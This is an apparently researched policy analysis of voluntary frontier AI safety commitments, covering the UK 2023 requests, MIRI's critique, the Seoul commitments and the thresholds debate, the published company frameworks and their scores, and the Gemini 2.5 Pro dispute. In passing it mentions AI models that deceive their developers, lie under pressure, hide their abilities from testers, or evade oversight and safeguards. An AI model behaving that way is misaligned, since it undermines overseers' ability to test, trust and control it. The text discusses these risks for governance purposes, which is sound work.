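The companies described very different work. OpenAI had a team trying to align superintelligence. Meta's section on research covered a network for academics, a workshop at the University of California, Berkeley, and a programme in which policymakers and companies try out draft rules. Both companies received full marks, OpenAI for an answer in which it said that existing alignment techniques would fail on systems much smarter than people.

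That score is correct under the rules, because the practice only requires a company to do research. A company can meet both this practice and the White House promise to advance safety research without making progress.

Most of the other practices don't have this problem. For example, preparing to withdraw a dangerous model makes the public somewhat safer even if the company never has to withdraw one. Scoring both practices on the same 0-to-2 scale makes them look like the same kind of achievement.

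Tighter wording would only partly help. An item about the share of computing power a company devotes to safety research would make OpenAI's 20% look much better than a workshop, but it would still measure effort. To measure progress, an item has to set a task that a company can try hard at and still fail, such as detecting a hidden aim that outside researchers have trained into a model.

Another approach is to commit to a result by a date. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Matthew Gray called OpenAI's plan to solve the alignment problem in four years "wildly unrealistic". He still greatly appreciated it because OpenAI had made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, and he wanted other companies to publish equally falsifiable plans. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team before the four years were up. Outsiders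 can see that this plan ended early, but OpenAI could still meet the British practice through any other safety research it did.

### A different judgement of the same policies

Gray contributed to a critique by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about controlling superintelligent AI. Soares published the critique just before the summit began. He skimmed the same six policies, Gray read them more closely, and both also drew on what they knew of the companies.

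Soares thought none of the policies was close to adequate. He would have given every company an F, though some "a much higher F grade than others". He ranked the companies in much the same order as the Cambridge-led review, with Anthropic first, Amazon fifth and Meta last. The main difference was OpenAI, which came fourth in the review but second in Soares's ranking and level with Anthropic in Gray's. Gray gave OpenAI credit for acknowledging that alignment was unsolved and predicting what it would take to solve it. The reviewers could not give credit for that because the government's list had no item covering it.

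Gray also doubted that anyone could learn much from comparing such documents. He saw little to evaluate unless a company rejected the request or gave an obviously bad answer. He asked whether it would matter if one company offered at most $15,000 for reporting a flaw and another offered $20,000. He thought outsiders needed to look at track records as well.

Gray found that the policies were largely about two subjects that call for different skills, keeping thieves out and releasing models safely. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to him the most serious in their thinking about release, but he doubted that their security was as impressive as Amazon's. He criticised Google DeepMind for changing the subject when it discussed monitoring AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The company described using its logs to tally the benefits to researchers, but Gray wanted to know whether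 anyone was using the system to design something harmful.

Gray was less fair to Microsoft. He accused it of never mentioning biological risks, but it had promised that outside experts would test its future models for dangerous capabilities related to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

### Why Soares thought the list could not make scaling safe

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues measured the companies against the government's list. Soares also judged the list itself and did not object to most of it.

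| Area | Soares's view |
|---|---|
| Capability scaling | No scaling is responsible at present, but stating conditions for a pause is a good first step |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Harmless, and useful in some circumstances |
| Reporting and information sharing | Clearly good |
| Security | Good, but publishing weights cannot continue indefinitely |
| Reports of vulnerabilities | Harmless |
| Identifying AI-generated material | Good, especially if somebody can track down violations |
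| Research on risks | Important, but the wording seems wrong |
| Misuse | Reasonable, but a weak defence against existential risks |
| Data controls | Fine, but minor |

Soares objected to the research item for a different reason than the reviewers did. The government wanted research to "identify and address" emerging risks, a phrase that suggested to him that companies would notice bad behaviour in a model, fix it and carry on. He thought researchers were more likely to discover that the whole modern approach to building AI could not safely produce superintelligence. He preferred the phrase "prioritizing technical AI alignment research", because alignment researchers might conclude that companies should abandon that approach.

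His broader argument depends on four premises, although he does not set them out as a list:

- AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if nobody had aligned it.
- Nobody knows how to align such a system, and there is only a faint hope of learning how in the coming decades.
- The listed practices can reveal a danger, delay it or keep a model away from criminals, but they cannot align a superintelligence.
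- Companies will continue to build more capable systems unless something stops them.

If all four are true, a company could follow every practice in the catalogue and still build something that kills everyone. Soares therefore wanted companies to stop scaling unless they could show that they really needed to go further, whereas even the most careful ones planned to continue unless certain warning signs appeared. He thought testing was mainly valuable because it might make the need for a shutdown obvious sooner.

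He also listed five steps for governments that he considered more important than asking companies for policies: limiting the computing power and capabilities of AI systems, monitoring chips centrally, stopping the development of better chips, setting up independent risk assessments, and planning for what to do "when we get to the brink".

MIRI's post proposes that a panel of independent actuaries, the specialists who calculate risks for insurers, carry out the risk assessments. They would estimate how dangerous each company was, without counting the value of its products, and help decide whether it could continue. In principle, the company would pay a premium to everyone it put at risk.

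The full catalogue includes independent audits and outside testing, but these have a narrower purpose. An auditor might confirm that a company had followed its own policy, even if that policy allowed a 5% chance of catastrophe. Soares wanted someone to estimate the chance of catastrophe itself. This would be very hard to do well, because actuaries normally work from records of past losses and none exist for superintelligent AI. The estimates would be educated guesses, but guesses by people with no stake in the company may still be better than its own assurances.

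Governments took a step in this direction at the summit. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported Rishi Sunak as saying that companies should not "mark their own homework". In a 2 November statement published by the UK government, governments recognised their increasing role in seeing that external evaluations took place. But these evaluations covered individual models, so nobody had to estimate the total risk a company was imposing.

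The more serious omission is a plan for what to do when companies find dangers they cannot fix. Suppose a leading company's tests indicate that its model is dangerous, the company cannot find a way to make it safe, and it pauses as promised. If a smaller group is six months behind, the pause delays the danger by about six months. The catalogue covers how one company should prepare to pause, including how to warn its customers. Soares asked what would happen if companies identified many risks that nobody could fix until long after the technology had become cheap and widely available, and he knew of no government with an answer.

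He left alignment research off his list of government priorities because he doubted that companies or regulators could tell whether it was making progress. He recommended investing in alternatives such as whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, during an indefinite worldwide halt to building more capable AI.

### Replies from people who think alignment is tractable

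Soares's argument depends heavily on alignment being out of reach, so someone can accept that superintelligence would be dangerous and still reject his conclusion. Soares himself wrote that red-teaming would be "essential and a central plank" if people were in a position to solve alignment. On a more hopeful view, the list that seemed nearly irrelevant is a sensible way to manage a difficult project, in which tests show when a company needs better methods, security prevents theft while researchers develop them, and a pause lasts months or years.

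On the hopeful view, a company only has to align its next model, which is somewhat more capable than the last, and it can use the last one to help. Nobody has to know today how to align a superintelligence. Both Anthropic and OpenAI described plans of this kind. OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment* likewise proposed to deal with each risk according to its impact and how much the company could do about it now.

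Soares's doubts about measuring progress apply to this plan too. If experts can't tell whether a human researcher has made progress on alignment, they may do no better with a thousand automated ones, which could produce convincing mistakes much faster. A method might also work on every model up to the first one capable of deceiving its developers. A defender can reply that checking a solution is often easier than finding it, and that researchers can practise on models whose flaws they planted themselves. This is a good reply for models similar to the ones they practised on, but it is less reassuring for a system much smarter than the people checking it, which OpenAI said its existing techniques could not handle.

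A practical reply is that stopping the development of better chips would require cooperation between rival governments, which had agreed at Bletchley to little more than a description of the problem. Getting companies to publish their policies took about two months. A weak measure that governments adopt may reduce risk more than a strong one that they don't, and Soares agreed that asking for the policies was "a fine step". This is a reason to support the list as a start, but it doesn't show whether the list would be enough.

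People working on alignment inside the companies may also take Soares's fears seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He considered the risk from current models low and worried mainly about AI systems that help to build more capable successors. A 10% chance of extinction is far above any risk tolerance that Anderson-Samways and colleagues found in other industries, so even an expert who thinks alignment will probably succeed has reason to want more than the 42 practices.

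## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024

When the UK government asked companies for their safety policies in autumn 2023, only Anthropic had published one on capability scaling. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to have such a policy when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The commitments are mainly about capability scaling, which the UK government's earlier catalogue of safety practices had listed as one option among many.

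In the preamble to the Seoul commitments, the companies commit to a list of existing practices, all taken from the White House commitments. Eight numbered paragraphs add new commitments, under which each company must set its own limits on severe risks, explain how it will stay within them, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

### Who signed

| Headquarters | First signatories, May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
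|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Nvidia, Magic |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Nine of the first sixteen signatories had also signed the White House commitments. Six of the other seven were based outside the United States, so the Seoul commitments extended the practices on the White House list to more companies abroad.

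The four later companies joined on Friday, 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Read literally, the deadline for their frameworks was the Paris summit, which opened the following Monday. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free model had recently caused a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price, did not join.

### What the preamble kept from the White House list

The companies affirm their commitment to "implement current best practices". The preamble then lists eight of these practices, in the same order as the White House list and often in the same words.

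| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Seoul preamble, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Five areas, from weapons to bias | "Severe and novel threats" |
| Information sharing | Among companies and governments, about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | No partners or topics named |
| Model weights | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards | The same |
| Outside reports of flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes | Incentives of any kind |
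| AI-generated audio and images | Watermarks, provenance data or both | No method named |
| Public reports | Capabilities, limitations and uses, plus effects on fairness and bias | Capabilities, limitations and uses |
| Research | Societal risks, including discrimination and privacy | Societal risks |
| Great challenges | Society's, such as climate change and cancer | The world's |

The British and Korean governments condensed the American list into one long sentence, omitting most of the detail and all references to bias, discrimination, fairness and privacy. This suits a document focused on severe risks, but it means that a company such as Samsung, which signed the Seoul commitments but not the American ones, never promised to report on its models' fairness.

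The label "current best practices" is also generous. Seven months earlier, the UK had treated the marking of AI-generated content as a subject for research. When it issued the Seoul commitments, it went back to the American wording, "develop and deploy", and called this a best practice.

### The eight paragraphs

Paragraphs I to V come under the first outcome, that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks. AGORA reproduces the full text.

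In Paragraph I, companies promise to assess a model's risks throughout its life, always before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. That phrase appears four times in the commitments and gives companies some discretion each time. The assessment should cover what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also take account of tests by outsiders, again as appropriate.

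In Paragraph II, each company commits to set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. It also commits to monitor how close its models are to those thresholds, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Trusted outsiders should help define the thresholds, including the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Zhipu.ai might therefore consult the Chinese government and Mistral AI the French government, and nothing requires the two governments to give compatible advice.

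The Seoul text lets companies base thresholds on risk, model capabilities, safeguards, how people use the model, or other factors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) uses "risk threshold" narrowly, for the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold instead describes what a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through a cyberattack. Companies can test for capability thresholds much more easily and were increasingly using them, but Koessler and colleagues thought it unclear whether such thresholds kept the risk acceptable. The Seoul text specifies that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not who should be able to do so.

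In Paragraph III, companies promise to describe how they will choose and apply safeguards. Its two examples are changing how a system behaves and securing unreleased weights. Some signatories publish their weights, though, and the Technology Innovation Institute reaffirmed in the UK government's press release that it would keep releasing its models openly. A company cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, so the safeguards have to work from the day of release.

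The commitments never mention alignment, and the closest measure they include is changing how a system behaves. In the press release, however, Zhipu.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, called for safety measures that align AI with human values.

Paragraph IV covers what a company does when a model reaches a threshold, including the promise to stop. In Paragraph V, companies agree to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four commitments, including how to define thresholds and how to tell whether safeguards work. In effect, they were admitting that they did not yet fully know how to keep those commitments. Paragraph V does not specify a sum or a target.

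The second outcome, accountability, has only one paragraph. In it, companies promise to adhere to Paragraphs I to V, assign roles and responsibilities, and provide "sufficient resources". These measures are all internal to the company. Making a named executive responsible for a threshold is useful, but that executive still answers to people who want to release the model.

The third outcome is transparency. Under Paragraph VII, companies publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should share the details they withhold from the public with trusted parties such as their home governments, as appropriate. Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess their models, their frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks,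 so a company can comply by stating that outsiders have no role.

### The promise to stop

Paragraph IV ends with the strictest promise in the text. If a company has no safeguards that would bring a model's risks under its thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy" that model. Neither of the earlier lists contained such a promise.

The promise has several conditions, and the company controls most of them. It sets its own thresholds. It also judges whether its safeguards are good enough, because the preceding sentence of the commitments allows companies to continue if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. Two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results, particularly if one is under financial pressure.

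A company usually discovers what a model can do by testing it after developing it. To keep the promise not to develop a dangerous model, it has to predict the danger before training or notice it partway through. If it finds out afterwards, it must not deploy the model, but the text doesn't specify what it should do with the weights. The text also doesn't define "deploy", so a company whose own engineers use an unreleased model every day might reasonably believe that it hasn't deployed it.

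Finally, companies can change their thresholds. The preamble allows their approaches to evolve with the science, provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. This is sensible, since a first threshold may turn out to be far too strict or too loose. But a company whose model is about to cross a threshold could raise it, publish an explanation and carry on. Outsiders would have to judge from the explanation whether the company made the change because of new science or to meet its release date.

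Some supporters described the promise in stronger terms than the text does. In the same press release, Yoshua Bengio welcomed a commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until companies can make them safe, though he added that regulation would have to accompany it. Under the text, a company halts a model that exceeds a threshold the company set itself, which may or may not be where extreme risk begins.

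Beth Barnes of METR was pleased that companies had agreed to set out "red lines", meaning points where development becomes unacceptably dangerous without adequate safeguards. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more strictly, to mean a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The Seoul text requires no red lines in that stricter sense, because a company can always proceed if it thinks its safeguards are sufficient.

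### A result that each company defines

The earlier lists mostly named actions, such as red-teaming a model or offering a bounty. The Seoul commitments also require actions, but their main requirement is a result, that risks stay below an intolerable level.

Requiring a result has an advantage over requiring a practice. A company can keep a commitment to red-team a dangerous model and still release it, but it cannot meet a demand for a result so easily. A required result can also cover dangers that nobody thought to list. But it protects people only if it is well defined, and the Seoul text leaves the definition to the company.

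An invented example shows how much depends on this. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from a type of attack by multiplying three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The harm due to an AI model is the difference between the totals with and without it.

Suppose a company declares a model intolerable if it would add more than $100 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks. Without the model, criminals attempt 10,000 serious attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $20 million, for a total of $10 billion a year. The company estimates that its new model would double both the number of attempts and the success rate. Annual damage would then be 20,000 × 10% × $20 million, or $40 billion, so the model would add $30 billion a year.

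The company can now easily satisfy all eight paragraphs. It has assessed the risk and set a threshold that an auditor could in principle check. It explains that $100 billion is about a fifth of what cybercrime already costs the world each year, based on a rough estimate of $500 billion cited by Anterola and colleagues. It gives an attack that closes a country's banks for a month as an example of an intolerable situation. It asks its home government for comments, names a responsible executive and publishes everything. Since $30 billion is well under the threshold, the company needs no new safeguards and never has to consider stopping.

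A competitor with a threshold of $5 billion would have to add safeguards to the same model or cancel it, yet both companies would be meeting their commitments. California's frontier AI law, SB-53, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage. That figure refers to a single incident, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that legislators would find a $100 billion threshold strange.

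The estimate is also easy to skew. If the success rate with the model were 30% instead of 10%, the model would add $110 billion and exceed the limit. Before release, the company would have little evidence about which figure was right and a strong incentive to prefer the lower one.

The main protection against a weak definition is that the company has to publish and explain it. Journalists and rivals could ridicule a threshold of $100 billion, and Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. This works only if companies publish their frameworks and somebody reads them. Eight of the twenty signatories had not published one by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

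The commitments also give critics very little to compare a threshold with. Paragraphs I to VIII do not name any severe risks, whereas the White House had listed weapons and cyberattacks. The signatories themselves emphasised different dangers. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, counted misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns, while most of the frameworks that followed concentrated on weapons, hacking and models that act on their own.

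In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Berkeley researchers Raman, Madkour and colleagues looked for a common definition or scale of intolerable risk and found none. They proposed their own, which includes large-scale discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons. They advised leaving a margin of safety below any threshold because the estimates are so uncertain, and argued for thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

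In May 2024, the governments had reasonable grounds for not setting a numerical threshold. They had almost no basis for choosing one, and the sixteen companies, from six countries, might not have accepted it. The governments planned to work on shared thresholds themselves.

### What the ministers agreed

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted their own statement. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier AI would be severe without appropriate safeguards. The text, which the Australian Government reproduces, expresses an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, but nobody promised to adopt them.

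The UK government's publicity was bolder, describing this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds. Michelle Donelan said that companies would establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and that countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". By her description, companies would still decide when a model was too dangerous to release, although governments would decide when its risks were severe.

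Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted that the ministers' statement lacked specificity. The statement was still more specific than the companies' commitments about what could go wrong, since it named chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. The ministers were concerned about both a model's ability and its propensity to evade oversight. They also acknowledged the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment", a subject the companies' text never mentions.

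### What became of the shared thresholds

That summer, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked the public how to set risk thresholds for advanced AI, and 45 people replied. Its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2024) describes the companies' promises as useful but unenforceable.

Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts in September and October 2024. They invited 379, and 166 took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

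| Statement about thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify them | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how they are set | 1.54 |
| They should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Only governments should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| Only companies should set them | −1.43 |

The sixteen companies had signed something fairly close to the idea these experts liked least, although the Seoul text does call for outside input. The experts generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together. But they were divided on how to justify a particular threshold, and about a third were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made them look more popular than they were.

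In May 2024, ministers planned to identify thresholds for frontier AI. Their plan led the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute to organise a two-hour session in February 2025, at a side event in Paris three days before the summit. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), described "an ongoing international conversation" about whether thresholds could be useful.

The speakers included specialists in nuclear and aviation safety. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. Regulators can work with such a number because they have decades of records. Frontier AI has few past incidents, and people use the same model for thousands of purposes, so participants thought a similar number would be hard to set. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing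 thresholds for it. The OECD's summary of the session, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, lists as an open question what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

France renamed the summit the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from safety towards adopting AI. The summit's final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), only notes the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits and does not mention thresholds. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had promised to work on thresholds, 21 signed the statement.

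The UK and the United States did not sign the Paris summit statement. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025) that the summit's programme also left out any follow-up with the companies that had promised frameworks.

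Governments have since sought commitments from companies again. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the plan as a continuation of self-regulation. Campaigners have also taken up the idea of common limits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces such efforts to Seoul and cites the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for clear and verifiable limits on universally unacceptable risks.

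In July 2026 there was still no common minimum. Anterola and colleagues found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and often relied on private tests that outsiders could not check. They warned that a company with a vague threshold puts pressure on stricter rivals to loosen theirs. They tried to work out common thresholds themselves, but their calculation for cyberattacks was only illustrative and rested largely on their own assumptions, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

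## The safety frameworks companies published after Seoul

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Outsiders can check this more easily than almost any other promise on the three lists, since they only have to look for a document online. Checking whether the document contains what the company promised takes more work.

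### Who published a framework

METR compared three safety frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025. By then the Seoul commitments had twenty signatories, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records what each had published.

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
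| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

IBM summarised its existing practices but did not set out a framework for severe risks. Samsung's document is about AI that runs on users' devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

At least two companies still had no published framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found none from Mistral AI or Zhipu (now Z.ai). Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. This may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework, since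 Meta wrote one while publishing the weights of its own models.

A watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta was among the ten even though it had published its framework a week early.

"Ten of sixteen" is a strict count, because companies that omitted one component fell short along with those that published nothing. At least four of the ten must have scored above an F. The group also criticised companies that had published on time, including OpenAI and Microsoft, for vague thresholds that left out some risks.

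### What the frameworks have in common

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
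| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies explained how they would change their policies, but only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had conditions for halting both development and deployment. Cohere had conditions for neither. By signing the Seoul commitments, all twelve had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This was the most demanding promise, and half of the published frameworks lacked at least part of it. METR counted only whether an element was present, so even the six frameworks with both conditions could be weak.

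Eleven of the twelve companies named chemical or biological weapons as a risk. The twelfth, Cohere, concentrated instead on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Cyberattacks and the automation of AI research were also common concerns.

Although the Seoul text does not mention alignment, several companies tried to cover it. Google DeepMind drafted thresholds for a model that understands its situation and evades oversight well enough to undermine human control, but labelled them illustrative. OpenAI listed a model's tendency to undermine its own safeguards as a subject for research but set no threshold for it.

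xAI did set a number. Its test asks a model a question neutrally, then puts the model under pressure to lie and compares the answers. To be deployed, a model must be dishonest less than half the time, so one that lied in 49% of cases would pass. xAI planned to add thresholds based on other tests. The existing one is easy to check, but few people would regard it as a reasonable standard of honesty.

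### One threshold against the Seoul text

Biological weapons are a good test of the Seoul wording because many companies have written thresholds for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic used similar wording in 2025, when the threshold also covered nuclear and radiological weapons.

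Under the Seoul commitments, companies should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but Anthropic's experience suggests that this is not possible for biological risk. In the February 2026 post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, since answering questions about a virus is different from growing one. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

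Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, so as a precaution it switched on the corresponding safeguards in May 2025, including programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material. This is a sensible way to use a threshold that nobody can measure precisely, but it depends on the company choosing to be cautious. Another company could decide from the same results to carry on without adding safeguards.

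The signatories also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds. Anthropic describes who it is worried about, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree, but does not explain how much help counts as significant or how large an increase in the chance of an attack it would accept.

The company's higher threshold, for new kinds of weapon, is much more precise. A model crosses it if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The company judges the model's effect against a world that has only the best AI of 2023. But nobody could test the whole threshold directly without trying to make such a weapon.

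Companies also had to give specific examples of situations they would find intolerable. For the lower threshold, Anthropic gives an example of a user but not of a catastrophe. Meta's framework is more helpful. One of its scenarios is a small group with low or moderate skills that can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures.

Companies were supposed to define the thresholds with help from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy gives outsiders a role in reviewing the company's risk reports, but it names none who helped choose this threshold. Some may have helped privately.

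Anthropic therefore did reasonably well on explanation, less well on examples, and poorly on making the threshold observable. A company can make a threshold easier to observe by measuring something simpler. xAI, for example, required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which anyone with the list of questions could check. But this measures how often a model refuses, and a user who found a jailbreak might get the answers anyway.

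### Scores on 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave reasons and suggested improvements for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Like the scores in earlier reviews, these scores depend on what companies had written. The researchers mostly recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledged that scoring required judgement. Siméon Campos worked on both the study and the risk management proposal that its criteria came from, so the study is not an independent test of whether those criteria are right.

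Its most useful figure is what the researchers call the peer ceiling, the overall score a company would get if it matched the best result any company had achieved on each criterion. The peer ceiling was 51%, almost three times the median.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
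| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 11 |

The gap between the median and the ceiling roughly measures how much a typical company could improve by adopting commitments that at least one other company has already made. It is largest for governance. For example, only Anthropic described a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. Other companies could appoint a risk officer or an auditor without waiting for research.

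In risk analysis, by contrast, a company could copy the best of its peers and still score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas analysing the risks of frontier AI may require methods that people are still developing, which would be a gap in knowledge.

Reluctance may also explain some of the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining the maximum risk it would accept. Writing down a limit, such as a one in 100,000 chance per year of a thousand deaths, requires no new science, although showing that a model stays below it may require a great deal. A company might also worry about how a written limit would look in court.

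The frameworks were weak on loss of control because companies typically described open research directions instead of the safeguards the researchers were looking for. Most companies also scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody had thought of yet.

### Whether standards from older industries fit

Stelling and colleagues borrowed their standards from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A company following these standards first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses a measure of danger and a measure of how well its safeguards work, and decides what level the safeguards must reach once the danger reaches a given level. For instance, it might decide that once a model can solve 60% of a set of difficult virology problems, its filters must block 99% of attempts to get help with such problems. The company leaves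 a margin for error and stops if its safeguards can't reach the required level. People who do not run the project check the decisions.

Internal auditing transfers easily to AI. An auditor can check whether a company ran its tests before a release without understanding how the model works, much as a bank's auditor can check that somebody approved a loan.

The measurements transfer less well. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, which is a poor approach if the first accident could be irreversible. AI models may also gain abilities quickly and unpredictably, and competition may push companies to put speed before safety. Unlike an aircraft wing, a model might also hide its abilities from the people testing it.

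Stelling and colleagues concluded that AI may need more preparation than older industries. This is persuasive as a standard to aim for, but it makes the scores harder to interpret, and the researchers accepted that low scores might be natural in such a young field. They still thought the frameworks were too vague to hold companies to account, because phrases such as "may consider" made it hard to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

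### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A dispute about Google depended on wording of this kind. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use for free, without publishing any information about safety tests. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described critics' view that this violated both the Seoul commitments and promises to the US government.

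The activist group PauseAI described what happened next in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card (a document describing a model and its tests) because the release was "experimental". Google published a card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, but it did not mention outside testing. On 28 April the company added a reference to external testers without naming them.

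On 29 August, in an open letter that PauseAI published, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word. They called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). They also objected that the six-page card contained little about outside tests, and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies had taken part in them.

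Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks, some by the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and other outside testers. TIME, which had received the letter in advance, reported that Google had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

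PauseAI relied on two paragraphs of the Seoul text. Under Paragraph I, companies assess a model before deploying it and consider results from outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and the paragraph sets no deadline for publishing anything. PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the spirit of this paragraph.

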